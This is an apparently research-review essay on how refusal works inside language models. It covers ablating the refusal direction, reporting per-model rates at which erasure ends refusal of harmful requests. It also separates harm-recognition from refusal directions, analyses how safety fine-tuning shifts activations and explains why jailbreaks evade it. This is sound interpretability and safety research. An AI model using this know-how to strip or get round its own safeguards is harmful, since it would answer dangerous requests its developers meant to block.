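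The source error is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. It was about 3% in the chat models that Kissane and colleagues tested. The explanation works only if this error stays low after the edit, because a model made incoherent by the edit has no good behaviour to transfer.

λ is zero if the family of predictors includes the rule "always answer", which never refuses in either domain. This is where the model's abilities matter. If we counted only useful answers as correct, and the model had never learned to give them for harmful requests, λ would be large. Erasing the refusal direction would then end refusals without producing much that was harmful.

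The edit changes the discrepancy term. Zhang and colleagues' linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with 99.7% accuracy, which gives an estimated half-discrepancy of 0.99. At that value, the bound allows the model to refuse every harmful request. The edit makes the two means equal, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way can do no better than chance, and the estimate falls to zero. If the true discrepancy were also zero, the model would refuse harmful requests no more often than harmless ones, which it refuses about 3% of the time.

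But equal means don't guarantee that. The wide and narrow bell curves described earlier had a half-discrepancy of about 0.32, which would still allow a refusal rate of up to 35%. Refusal nearly disappeared in most of Arditi and colleagues' models, which therefore suggests that the later layers depend mainly on the mean difference and make little use of other differences between the prompts.

Removing the refusal direction doesn't seem to bring harmful answers back in every model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested newer models with a more limited form of erasure.

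| Model | Harmful requests refused before | After erasing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% |

In a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, the best single direction turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers.

The bound also gives a minimum for the discrepancy. If the edited Llama model declined 3% of harmless requests, half the discrepancy must have been at least 0.445, since 3% plus anything smaller would not reach 47.5%. In that case, the edit can't have matched the two kinds of prompt in everything that Llama's refusals depend on.

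### Why matched prompts rule out selective refusal

For a developer, the model makes an error when it refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one. If the activations for the two kinds of request are fully matched, the model refuses the same share of both, like the spam filter on matched mail, so its two error rates add up to 1. For example, a model that refuses 3% of harmless requests also refuses only 3% of harmful ones and answers the other 97%.

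The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues guarantees only that the two error rates sum to at least ½ here, and they acknowledge that it isn't always tight. But it holds for any algorithm, as *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) stresses, so retraining the later layers couldn't restore selective refusal if the activations they receive stayed fully matched across the two kinds of prompt. An earlier part of the model would first have to separate the prompts again.

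The argument also gives the minimum separation a selective model needs. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The activations that lead to refusal then contain 90% of the harmful distribution and 3% of the harmless one, so the two distributions differ by at least 0.87 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Every model that refuses selectively has a separation of this kind. Refusal is easy to remove because so much of this separation lies along one direction.

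### The reference point

Matching the means makes a model treat harmful and harmless requests alike, but it doesn't determine whether the model answers both or refuses both. In the earlier toy example, harmless prompts had an activation of 2 after training, harmful ones had 4, and a unit that drives refusal fired above 3. Shifting both groups to the same activation equalises their means, whether that activation is above or below 3.

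| Where both groups end up | Activation | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Answers both |
| The harmless mean | 2 | Answers both |
| The pooled mean, with equal numbers of each | 3 | Sits exactly at the threshold |
| The harmful mean | 4 | Refuses both |

Ablation puts both groups at zero along the refusal direction. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object that zero has no special meaning there. Typical activations can lie far from zero, and a model's usual level of a behaviour need not be "none". They therefore measure refusal along the refusal direction r from a reference activation h₀:

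α = r · (h − h₀) / ‖r‖²

The constant term from h₀ makes this function affine instead of linear. If h₀ is the harmless mean, α is 0 for the average harmless prompt and 1 for the average harmful one. Setting α to 0 is the same as removing the component along r only if the harmless mean has no such component.

In Hermes Eagle, a recurrent language model, plain removal of the direction produced strings of meaningless characters, but removal with the harmless mean as the reference point produced coherent text. Both edits equalise the means, so matching the means can't explain the difference. Plain removal probably moved the activations outside the range that the later layers can handle. This would raise the source error in the bound, because the activations for harmless prompts would leave that range too.

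Marshall and colleagues also found support for the matching account. When they gave all prompts the same α in Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless requests had much more similar refusal rates than when they only added a multiple of r. Refusal therefore seems to depend heavily on α. But the rates still differed, and in preliminary tests *LEACE*, which also equalises the means, was no better and often worse, so something beyond the difference in means still affected refusal.

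### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A rival explanation is that ablation removes only the decision to refuse, and the model still recognises harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues' experiment can't rule this out, because their models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The difference of means could therefore represent either harm or refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". The yoga reply is also ambiguous. Adding the direction may have changed the model's assessment of yoga, or the model may have started to refuse and then given a typical reason for refusing.

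To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need prompts where the two don't coincide. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind the lower bound) used harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. At one point in the prompt, the activations clustered by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered lay close to other harmful requests. At a later point, they clustered by whether the model refused. The difference of means at the earlier point gave a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.

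Zhao, Huang and colleagues then tested whether the two directions affect behaviour differently. They took harmless requests, added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They concluded that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement.

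The second half of this result is weaker than the first. Commenting on the authors' online post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether "No" counted as a refusal in this test. The authors confirmed that it did and agreed that the direction may work by producing refusal words. If it only makes words like "No" more likely, the reply would stay the same even if the model's judgement had changed.

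Later work has found mixed support for the first half. In a similar test by Reblitz-Richardson, the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result disappeared in a version of the test that compared the harm direction with random directions of equal size.

Further training gives the rival account more support. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the internal harmfulness signal. A detector they built from that signal correctly classified 75% of the persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. The information about harm was still present when the model answered these requests.

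In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. The angle between the two directions varied across a model's layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were closely aligned around the middle layers and nearly perpendicular towards the end. The harm signal could also be weak while the model processed a request, then return while it wrote the harmful answer.

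Ablating the refusal direction also removes any part of the harmfulness direction that lies along it. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is c, ablation removes a fraction c² of the harmfulness direction's squared length. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, so ablation there would remove less than 3%. With a cosine of 0.9, it would remove 81%.

Harm can remain detectable after an edit that makes the class means equal, because the edit equalises the means only of the activations used to compute the direction. Activations at other tokens can still have different means, and later layers can use them through attention.

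### Where the analogy breaks down

Under the Ben-David bound, a small discrepancy between harmful and harmless prompts guarantees that the model treats them alike, but similar treatment doesn't show that the discrepancy is small. Suppose a model stores one number at each of two tokens. The first number is 4 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and it makes the model refuse. The second is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and it affects only how the model answers questions about harm. Erasing the first number ends refusal, but the second still separates the prompts perfectly.

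The discrepancy is now zero for predictors that use only the first number, but as large as possible for predictors that can also use the second. The two accounts are therefore compatible if the matching covers only the information the refusal decision uses, but they conflict if the model is claimed to be unable to distinguish the two kinds of prompt at all. The return of harmful answers is evidence only for the narrower claim, that the prompts match in the information the refusal decision uses.

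The eraser is guaranteed to match the means only on the data used to fit it, as He and colleagues note. Even where the means match, the distributions may still differ. This could matter for refusal, because Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. An edit that matches the average harmful prompt to the average harmless one may leave prompts about fraud on one side of the harmless mean and prompts about weapons on the other.

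Later layers can also rebuild a signal from what remains. In OLMo-3, many components contribute to the refusal signal, and the largest accounts for only about 12% of the total that Reblitz-Richardson measured. A different way of erasing the refusal direction in the same model changed its decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests. It switched from answering to refusing on 33 of them and from refusing to answering on 17, so it refused 16 more requests than before. Random directions of the same size changed no decisions.

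There were more new refusals than we would expect if the edit had simply made harmful prompts look harmless or deleted the decision to refuse. Later layers may have reconstructed the decision from other information, or zero may have been a poor reference point for some prompts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Telling the accounts apart

Refusal rates don't show why a model has stopped refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the model's representation of harm may have degraded, or something may have cut the link from that representation to refusal. The first problem calls for more or better safety data, and the second for repairing the link.

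The two accounts do make different predictions about a model after ablation, if we take the matching account in its strong form.

| Test on the edited model | Harmful and harmless prompts match everywhere | Only the decision to refuse is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new classifier to detect harm from any of the activations | No better than chance | Accurate |
| Ask the model whether a request is harmful | Same answers for both kinds | Mostly correct answers |
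| Retrain only the later layers to refuse | Refusal can't become selective | Refusal can become selective |

The third test follows from the lower bound. It would work only if the edit stayed in place and the later layers could not get information about harm any other way.

Reblitz-Richardson ran experiments close to the first two tests. Linear probes for moral content were 100% accurate before and after ablation in OLMo-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. This result counts against a complete match, but the probes distinguished moral from neutral text, not harmful from harmless requests. They could also have missed a partial loss, because their accuracy was already at the maximum.

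The models' own moral judgements are more informative. After ablation, OLMo-3 judged two more of 48 scenarios correctly and Qwen2.5 judged three fewer. Both changes were within the range that random ablations produced. Both models had also stopped refusing harmful requests altogether, so the results favour the view that ablation removed their decision to refuse and left their judgement intact. Llama-3.1 judged seven fewer scenarios correctly, well outside the random range. Its judgement had already worsened when ablation was at half strength, even though it still refused 90% of harmful requests.

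Another experiment suggests why Llama differs. Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similar requests and copied parts of the activations from one request to its partner. In OLMo-3, copying 16 directions that carry moral content moved the moral-judgement signal 66% as far as a full copy did, but the refusal signal only 24% as far. Refusal in that model seemed to depend mainly on a narrow harm signal. In a similar test on Llama, the figures were 79% for moral judgement and 85% for refusal, so the two drew on much the same information, and removing one could plausibly damage the other. The OLMo comparison used only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap included zero.

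A more direct test would use harmful and harmless requests with the same topics and similar wording. Researchers would train new classifiers, including nonlinear ones, on the edited model's activations and ask the model itself whether each request is harmful. If both failed on requests that the model had judged correctly before the edit, ablation would have removed the recognition of harm. If only the model failed, the information would still be in its activations, but the model would no longer be using it.

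## Does safety fine-tuning change more than the mean?

Ablation experiments show what a tuned model relies on when it refuses. They are weaker evidence about what safety training changed, because the model may rely on a difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts that was already present in the base model. To find out what training changed, researchers have to run the same prompts through the base and tuned models and compare the activations.

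### One vector for every prompt

Under Reading A, fine-tuning moves every prompt's activations by the same vector. The best evidence for this comes from Gröger and colleagues, who found that one trained constant vector per layer can match LoRA fine-tuning on reasoning and knowledge tasks. But none of their 26 benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones, so the result doesn't settle whether safety training works this way.

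The benchmark most like selective refusal is "conditional echo", in which the model must repeat its input when a condition holds. The trained vectors got 78% of the answers exactly right on average. Vectors computed directly from activations, such as the difference between the mean activations with and without the behaviour, got 23% at best. Across all nine behaviours in the study, the trained vectors averaged 0.68, compared with 0.17 for the best computed ones. A constant shift can therefore work well where a difference of means doesn't, and refusal may be unusual in that a difference of means works reasonably well for it.

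Another experiment suggests that a constant vector is enough when the base model's activations already encode the right answer linearly. Gröger and colleagues invented six rules that assign one of three answers to a list of made-up words. Before any training, they checked whether a linear probe could recover the right answer from the base model's activations. In all four models tested, constant vectors learned the rules for which the probe succeeded, such as those based on the first letter or the number of words, with 70% to 100% accuracy on new lists. On the other rules, such as one based on the number of vowels, their accuracy stayed near chance, which is one third. LoRA reached up to 55% on the vowel rule, so it can add something the base model lacks.

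If the same holds for refusal, a constant shift could be enough to teach a model to refuse ordinary harmful requests, since base models already seem to distinguish those from harmless ones. It would fail where the base model doesn't represent the harm, as might happen with a well-disguised request. It would also fail to generalise an arbitrary policy, such as a list of forbidden topics that follows no general principle. When Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors on eight entries of a 26-entry lookup table, which is much like such a list, the models correctly answered 28% of prompts about those entries and 0.1% of prompts about the rest.

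The vectors also had to be about the right length. Across the nine behaviours, they typically kept at least 90% of their effect only when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained length. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that adding a refusal direction to base models could make them refuse harmless requests too.

### A large shift can hide a change in spread

In the LoRA models, the average movement accounts for 83% of the total squared length. This share doesn't establish that the change is close to a pure mean shift, because it only compares the average movement with the variation around it. The effect on the covariance depends on how large that variation is relative to the original spread of the activations.

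Suppose training turns each activation h into h + v + u, where v is the average movement and u varies from prompt to prompt and averages zero. If u is uncorrelated with h, then

Σ(tuned) = Σ(base) + Σ(u)

Suppose that, in one dimension, the average squared movement is 100, of which 83 comes from v and 17 from u. If the base activations have a variance of 4, training raises it to 21, more than five times its original value. If they have a variance of 400, training raises it to 417, an increase of about 4%. The share from v is 83% in both cases, so that share alone doesn't determine the relative change in variance.

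Under reading C, training moves only the harmful prompts. If it moves each of them by the same v, the same measure gives a share equal to the fraction of prompts that are harmful. For example, if half the prompts are harmful, the average movement is v/2, with a squared length of ‖v‖²/4, while the average squared movement is ‖v‖²/2, so the average movement's share is 50%. With one harmful prompt in ten, it is 10%. Under reading A, the share is 100% for any mix, so measuring it on two different mixes of prompts would distinguish the two readings.

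A part's size is also a poor guide to how much it affects behaviour. Gröger and colleagues repeated part of their study without LoRA's restriction to a few directions. The resulting weight updates had a median stable rank of 47. Stable rank measures how many directions carry a matrix's size, and equals the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries) divided by the squared spectral norm (the square of the most the matrix can stretch a unit vector). Although these updates used many directions, they added nearly the same vector to every input. This constant part made up 95% of the squared length of what they added, compared with 90% for LoRA. Yet on four behaviours, such as answering in French, the constant part alone preserved only 69% of the gain, compared with 87% for LoRA.

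### What a change to the weights can do

Fine-tuning changes weights, so it affects activations only indirectly. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out when a small change to the weights has the same effect as a change to the activations. They focus on the MLP, the part of each layer that multiplies an activation by weight matrices, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a final matrix and adds the result to the original activation.

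Small changes to the MLP's earlier matrices have an effect of much the same form as a shift in its input. Changing the last matrix by ΔW adds another term, ΔWm, where m is the vector of the MLP's internal values. A shift before the MLP doesn't produce this term. A vector added after the MLP can reproduce it, but only if that vector varies with the input, because m does.

One of their examples shows how this affects the readings. A layer turns a number x into x + F(x), where F(x) = max(0, x) is the MLP's contribution. Suppose harmless prompts have x values around −4 and harmful ones around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows three ways to raise the mean output for harmful prompts from 8 to 12. It ignores the very few values that fall on the opposite side of zero from their group's mean.

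| Change | Output | Harmless: mean, standard deviation | Harmful: mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x + F(x) | −4, 1 | 8, 2 |
| Add a constant | x + F(x) + 4 | 0, 1 | 12, 2 |
| Reweight the MLP's contribution | x + 2F(x) | −4, 1 | 12, 3 |
| Rescale the whole output | 1.5(x + F(x)) | −6, 1.5 | 12, 3 |

Adding a constant moves the harmless prompts too, as in reading A. Reweighting the MLP's contribution does not move them, as in reading C, because F is zero for them. But it spreads out the harmful prompts unless F is the same for all of them, because those with a larger F move further. A weight update that acts only on harmful prompts is therefore likely to change their spread as well as their mean.

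Adila and colleagues also tested how much using a constant hurts performance. They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks. Adapters that apply a linear map to each layer's output came within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. One constant vector per layer fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short.

Gröger and colleagues found the opposite, with constant vectors beating full fine-tuning by 2.8 points. The difference may come from how the two groups trained their vectors. Gröger and colleagues chose a learning rate for each model and task, and the best rates differed by a factor of up to 1,000. Adila and colleagues chose from five values. The tasks also differed. One of the largest losses in Adila and colleagues' study, 11.8 points, was on long nested calculations with lists. Whether a constant vector is enough seems to depend on the task and on how thoroughly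 one searches for the vector. Neither group tested constant vectors on refusal.

Nonlinear adapters did about as well as linear ones in models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. A linear adapter can change the mean and covariance of the activations at the layer where it acts, but it can't otherwise reshape their distribution. Changing higher moments directly therefore apparently had little benefit on the task used for this comparison.

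### Training that acts on harmful prompts

The main evidence for reading C comes from Jain and colleagues, who found that safety fine-tuning in their small models affected unsafe inputs and hardly affected safe ones. They scaled all activations to the same length before measuring this, so the difference came from their directions.

The weight change also produced outputs mostly in directions that the old weights hardly used. Further training on ordinary instructions did this much less. In these models, safety training therefore gave unsafe inputs a component that the old weights could not have produced at that point in the network, rather than only strengthening an existing response.

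Reading C predicts that a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusal, will succeed if training fails to move its activations. As predicted, Jain and colleagues found that the activations of successful jailbreaks resembled those of safe inputs, and that the weight change had no noticeable effect on those activations. When they scaled up the weight change beyond its trained size, a model trained on examples of refusal became more robust to jailbreaks and still performed well on safe inputs.

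But safety training also stretched the unsafe cluster, so unsafe inputs did not all move by the same vector. Afterward, a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variance in the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% in the safe cluster. The stretching contradicts the strict form of reading C, under which the unsafe cluster would keep its shape. The difference between the clusters also contradicts reading B, under which they have the same covariance.

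A simple weight update could have this effect. Suppose training adds the matrix abᵀ to a layer's weights, where a and b are vectors. The layer's output for an input z then shifts by a(b·z), so all outputs shift along a, but by different amounts. The mean shift is a(b·μ), where μ is the mean input, and the shifts have variance ‖a‖² Var(b·z) along a. If safe inputs have almost no component along b, their outputs barely change. The result is close to reading C, with additional variance along the direction of the mean shift.

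The variance could also have grown because training moved some unsafe inputs and missed others. Suppose the unsafe cluster started with 12% of its variance along one direction, and all the new variance lies along that direction. To reach 62%, the new variance must be 1.3 times the cluster's original total variance. If training moved half the inputs by one vector and left the other half in place, the vector would have to be about 2.3 times as long as the inputs' original typical distance from their mean. Such a split seems less likely in a well-trained model, which should move nearly all unsafe inputs, but we can't rule it out from the variance alone.

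Safety training also had some effect on safe inputs. Jain and colleagues measured how strongly the model's most confident output responded to small changes in the input. After safety training, this sensitivity fell for unsafe inputs and rose for safe ones. The rise for safe inputs is compatible with their activations staying in place, because a small change can now move an input towards the region where the model refuses.

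The variance figures come from models with a single fixed refusal, while real models refuse in more varied ways and are trained on messier data. Clusters are more distinct in the chat versions of Llama, but this doesn't show that the covariance changes in the same way there, because clustering concerns the means.

### Several directions are not the same as higher moments

Studies that find more than one refusal direction refute the claim that all refusal depends on one vector, but they don't necessarily refute the mean-shift account. Each of those directions can be a difference between means, and if they all are, the studies provide no evidence about spread or shape.

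For example, suppose a model handles two kinds of harmful prompt, fraud and weapons, in equal numbers. Before training, the activations for both kinds follow the same two-dimensional normal distribution, centred on the origin, with uncorrelated coordinates that each have variance 1. Training shifts the activations for every fraud prompt by (√3, 1) and for every weapons prompt by (√3, −1). Both shifts have length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5.

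For each kind of prompt, only the mean has changed. The mean of all harmful prompts together moves to (√3, 0), and their variance in the second coordinate rises from 1 to 2. The kurtosis in that coordinate falls from 3 to 2.5, because the two kinds now form overlapping clumps on either side of the mean. Someone who didn't know about the two kinds could conclude that training had changed the shape of the harmful distribution.

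The general formula is the same as for harmful and harmless prompts pooled together, with more groups. If a fraction pₖ of the harmful prompts belongs to kind k, with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ, then

Σ(harmful) = Σₖ pₖΣₖ + Σₖ pₖ(μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

where the large Σₖ at the start of each term stands for a sum over kinds and μ is the mean of all harmful prompts. New mean directions affect only the last term. To show that training changes more than means, a study has to find a change in the covariance or shape within each kind.

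Conversely, movement along a single direction doesn't imply a pure mean shift. In the example with the matrix abᵀ, prompts all move along one direction but by different distances, which changes the covariance.

| What training does to harmful prompts | Mean of all harmful prompts | Covariance of all harmful prompts | Covariance within each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves all of them by one vector | Changes | Same | Same |
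| Moves each kind by its own vector | Usually changes | Usually changes | Same |
| Moves them by varying distances along one direction | Usually changes | Changes | Usually changes |
| Spreads them out around the same mean | Same | Changes | Usually changes |

Researchers have some choice in how finely they divide prompts into kinds. If each kind contained only a few nearly identical prompts, almost any change could count as a collection of mean shifts. The distinction is useful only if researchers define broad kinds before looking at the activations.

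### A map from old activations to new ones

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares activations in a realistic model before and after safety training. The model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had already had safety training and was trained further to refuse a range of jailbreaks. About half of the training data were harmless requests. Average harmfulness across the jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a standard scale, and the model correctly chose whether to refuse or answer for 90% of requests.

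For each layer, they found the affine map that best predicts the new activations from the old:

h(tuned) ≈ Wh(base) + b

Under reading A, W is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b is the constant shift. The matrix W − I therefore describes how the movement varies from prompt to prompt. Pan and colleagues split this matrix into perpendicular directions and ranked them by how much each contributes to its size.

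A few directions accounted for most of the change. With supervised training on refusals, one direction was enough in the early layers, more were needed in later ones, and one was enough again in the last layers. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, the number needed kept rising towards the last layers. In later layers, the direction that accounted for the most change predicted refusals about as well as the usual refusal direction.

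The smaller directions seem to track features of particular jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting or a role for the model to play. These labels are tentative, because Pan and colleagues interpreted the directions by tracing which words in a prompt contributed most to each one, partly with a prompt they wrote themselves. Firmer evidence comes from their experiments removing directions. Removing one of the smaller directions made the model much worse at refusing one family of jailbreaks, but it still refused the others. When they removed the largest direction, the model stopped refusing altogether.

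These results count against a strict form of reading A, since the movement depends on the prompt. They don't show how far the model departs from reading A, because the analysis leaves out the constant shift b, which could be much larger than everything that W − I describes.

Nor do they show that training changed the covariance within a group. If W differs from I, the map generally changes the covariance of all the prompts together, from Σ to WΣWᵀ. But a pure mean shift of the harmful prompts would also produce such a W. Suppose that training moves every harmful prompt by v and no harmless prompt at all. The best affine prediction of the movement is v multiplied by the best affine guess at whether the prompt is harmful. If that guess is w·h plus a constant, then

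W − I = vwᵀ

This matrix has a single direction, even though neither group has changed shape. If each of several kinds of jailbreak moves by its own vector, W − I contains one such term for each kind. We would then expect something like one large direction and several smaller ones linked to jailbreak styles.

The same formula may explain why Pan and colleagues found that their directions had cosines near zero with the refusal direction, even though some predicted refusal well. They suggest that the refusal direction combines many safety features. However, their directions describe which part of the old activation determines the movement, so they correspond to w, not v. The best w for telling two groups apart gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. For example, if the means differ by (10, 1) and the variances are 100 and 1, w points along (0.1, 1), and its cosine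 with the difference of means is only 0.2.

Overall, the study fits a version of reading C in which training moves different kinds of harmful prompt by different vectors. It concerns the last stage of training, when an already cautious model learned to recognise jailbreaks. The initial refusal training may have produced a simpler change.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, and those refusals have different directions. Joad and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that their pairwise cosines were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering a model along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. After they removed the safety direction, the refusal rates in categories unrelated to safety were still 0.3 to 0.5.

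Geometry may explain all three results. Suppose the 11 directions have the same length and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. Each direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with their average. If refusal depends mainly on the component along this average in later layers, adding any of the directions will have much the same effect.

Removing the safety direction would remove only part of the other directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the safety direction would keep 87% of its length. Its component along the average would fall by half, which could leave some refusals above the model's threshold and others below it. This is only a rough check, because the actual refusal rates would depend on where each category started and how sharp the threshold is.

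The cosines are evidence against a single refusal direction for every purpose. But a difference of means for each category is still a first moment, like the vectors for fraud and weapons in the plane. The results support several mean shifts that feed into a shared decision, and they give no reason to think training changed the spread within any category. Because the directions describe a tuned model, we can't use them to distinguish reading A from reading C either.

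### Evidence about covariance

Nanfack and colleagues (2026) found that, in most of the models they tested, edits that accounted for both the mean and covariance weakened refusal more than edits that accounted for the mean alone. If refusal depended only on means, accounting for covariance should not have weakened it further, but their comparison varied other things too.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, studied how training affects covariance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B several times on 100,000 examples, varying the proportion of safety data. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to activations pooled across many prompts and layers. They report that models trained with a higher proportion of safety data had their variance concentrated in fewer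 directions and refused more harmless requests.

| Share of safety data | Alignment with the model trained on none | Reported false-refusal figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

The alignment figure is the cosine between one principal direction in each model and the corresponding direction in the model trained without safety data. By this measure, the direction turned by about 41 degrees in the model trained only on safety data. A direction can turn without the variance becoming more concentrated, so these figures don't directly support the claim about concentration.

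The false-refusal figures are also hard to interpret. A rate of 63% seems very high for a model trained on no safety data, and Liu and colleagues call it a "precision", which would be a different quantity. Increasing the share of safety data also meant using fewer ordinary instructions, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

Pooling the layers also makes the covariance hard to interpret. In this model, the average length of an activation grows about a hundredfold from the first layer to the last, so much of the variance in the pooled set must come from differences between layers. A shift in the mean at some layers would change the pooled covariance even if the covariance within each layer stayed the same. The paper's plots of how safety and general prompts move through the layers also show averages. To test for a change in the second moment, one would need to compare covariances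 at each layer, separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

Liu and colleagues also tried to change the variance during training by adding a term to the loss. The score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 0.51 to 0.86, safety scores improved, and general abilities stayed about the same. This would be stronger evidence than a correlation, but it is unclear what the term does. The abstract describes it as a penalty on concentrated variance, but the printed formula is minus the share of variance in the top few directions, so minimising it would make the variance more concentrated. If they trained with the formula as printed, greater concentration went with fewer false refusals, the opposite of their explanation for over-refusal.

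## Why does ordinary refusal training produce such a concentrated change?

Studies by Jain and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues suggest that safety training acts mostly along a few directions, whatever it does to the spread of activations. A model's activations can change along thousands of directions, so this concentration needs an explanation. The most specific explanation starts from the first word of a refusal.

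### Refusals that open with the same word

At its last layer, a language model has one vector for each token in its vocabulary. These vectors are the columns of a matrix W. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its vector with the activation h and adding a constant, then turns the scores into probabilities p. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on the first token of a refusal is −log of the probability that the model gives that token. Labunets starts from the gradient of this loss with respect to h:

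g = W(p − e)

where e is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The formula holds because raising the score of token k changes the loss at the rate p(k), minus 1 if k is the correct token, and each score changes with h at a rate given by that token's vector.

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h towards the vector of the correct first token and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", training pushes h towards the vector for "I" on every harmful prompt, whether the prompt is about fraud or weapons. The rest of the push differs between prompts only as much as the model's predictions do.

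Training changes activations only through the weights, so they don't move exactly along these pushes. If J is the matrix of rates at which an activation changes with the weights, a small training step of size η moves the activation by about −ηJJᵀg. J differs between prompts, so the same push can move their activations somewhat differently.

Labunets also proves how the choice of openings limits the number of directions. Stack the vectors e for all N training examples as the rows of a matrix E. Then

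stable rank of E = 1 / (share of examples with the commonest first token)

Each row of E contains a single 1, so its squared Frobenius norm is N. EᵀE is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is the number of times a particular token comes first, so the squared spectral norm of E is the largest of these counts. Dividing N by that count gives the result.

If 80% of refusals open with the same token, the stable rank is 1/0.8 = 1.25, whether the other 20% share one opening or use hundreds. Adding rare alternatives to a stock phrase therefore barely raises the stable rank. With 16 equally common openings, it is 16.

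Real models seem to be close to the minimum stable rank of 1. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". All three phrases start with "I", so a training set that resembled these replies would have a stable rank of at most 1.04.

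The gradients depend on the model's predictions as well as on E. Suppose a finished model is certain to begin with "I", and someone trains it further on m other openings, all equally common. Each row of P − E, where P stacks the predictions, then has a 1 for "I" and a −1 for the new opening. The stable rank of P − E is 2m/(m + 1), which is 1.88 for 16 openings and never reaches 2, because every example also lowers the probability of "I". Labunets found a similar pattern after taking 80 prompts that the model had refused with replies beginning "I" and pairing them with up to 16 different openings. The stable rank of the last-layer gradients rose at first but soon levelled off, although it was about twice as high earlier in the model.

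### The experiments on OLMo-2 1B

To test whether these pushes produce the refusal direction, Labunets took one tiny training step on each harmful prompt separately and measured how the prompt's activation moved. Steps towards a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards random English words moved them the opposite way. The movements and the refusal residuals (each harmful activation minus the harmless mean) had similar stable ranks of around 1 to 3, out of a possible 60 for 60 prompts. With a stable rank of s, the leading direction accounts for 1/s of the total squared size, so here it accounted for between about a third and nearly all of the total.

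The leading direction of the movements only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.56. The low stable rank is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Labunets did not subtract the residuals' own mean before computing it. Any two sets of prompts with a large difference in means would therefore give a low value, with or without refusal training. The low rank suggests that the mean difference is large compared with the scatter, but not that training left the scatter unchanged.

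Labunets studied the released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and found no effective refusal direction in the base checkpoint, though the method may have missed other refusal mechanisms there. A direction appeared with supervised fine-tuning, but erasing it reduced refusal much less at that stage than at later ones. The direction and the stable ranks were much the same at all these stages, so something else must also affect how fragile refusal is.

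In the most direct test, Labunets varied the openings of the refusals. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the finished model answered and paired them with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Labunets then trained a separate copy of the model on each set and compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank and a smaller fall in refusal when one direction was removed. Over the whole of training, the largest such fall in the refusal rate was 0.55 with eight openings and 0.375 with 16, or 22 and 15 questions if Labunets measured both on the same 40.

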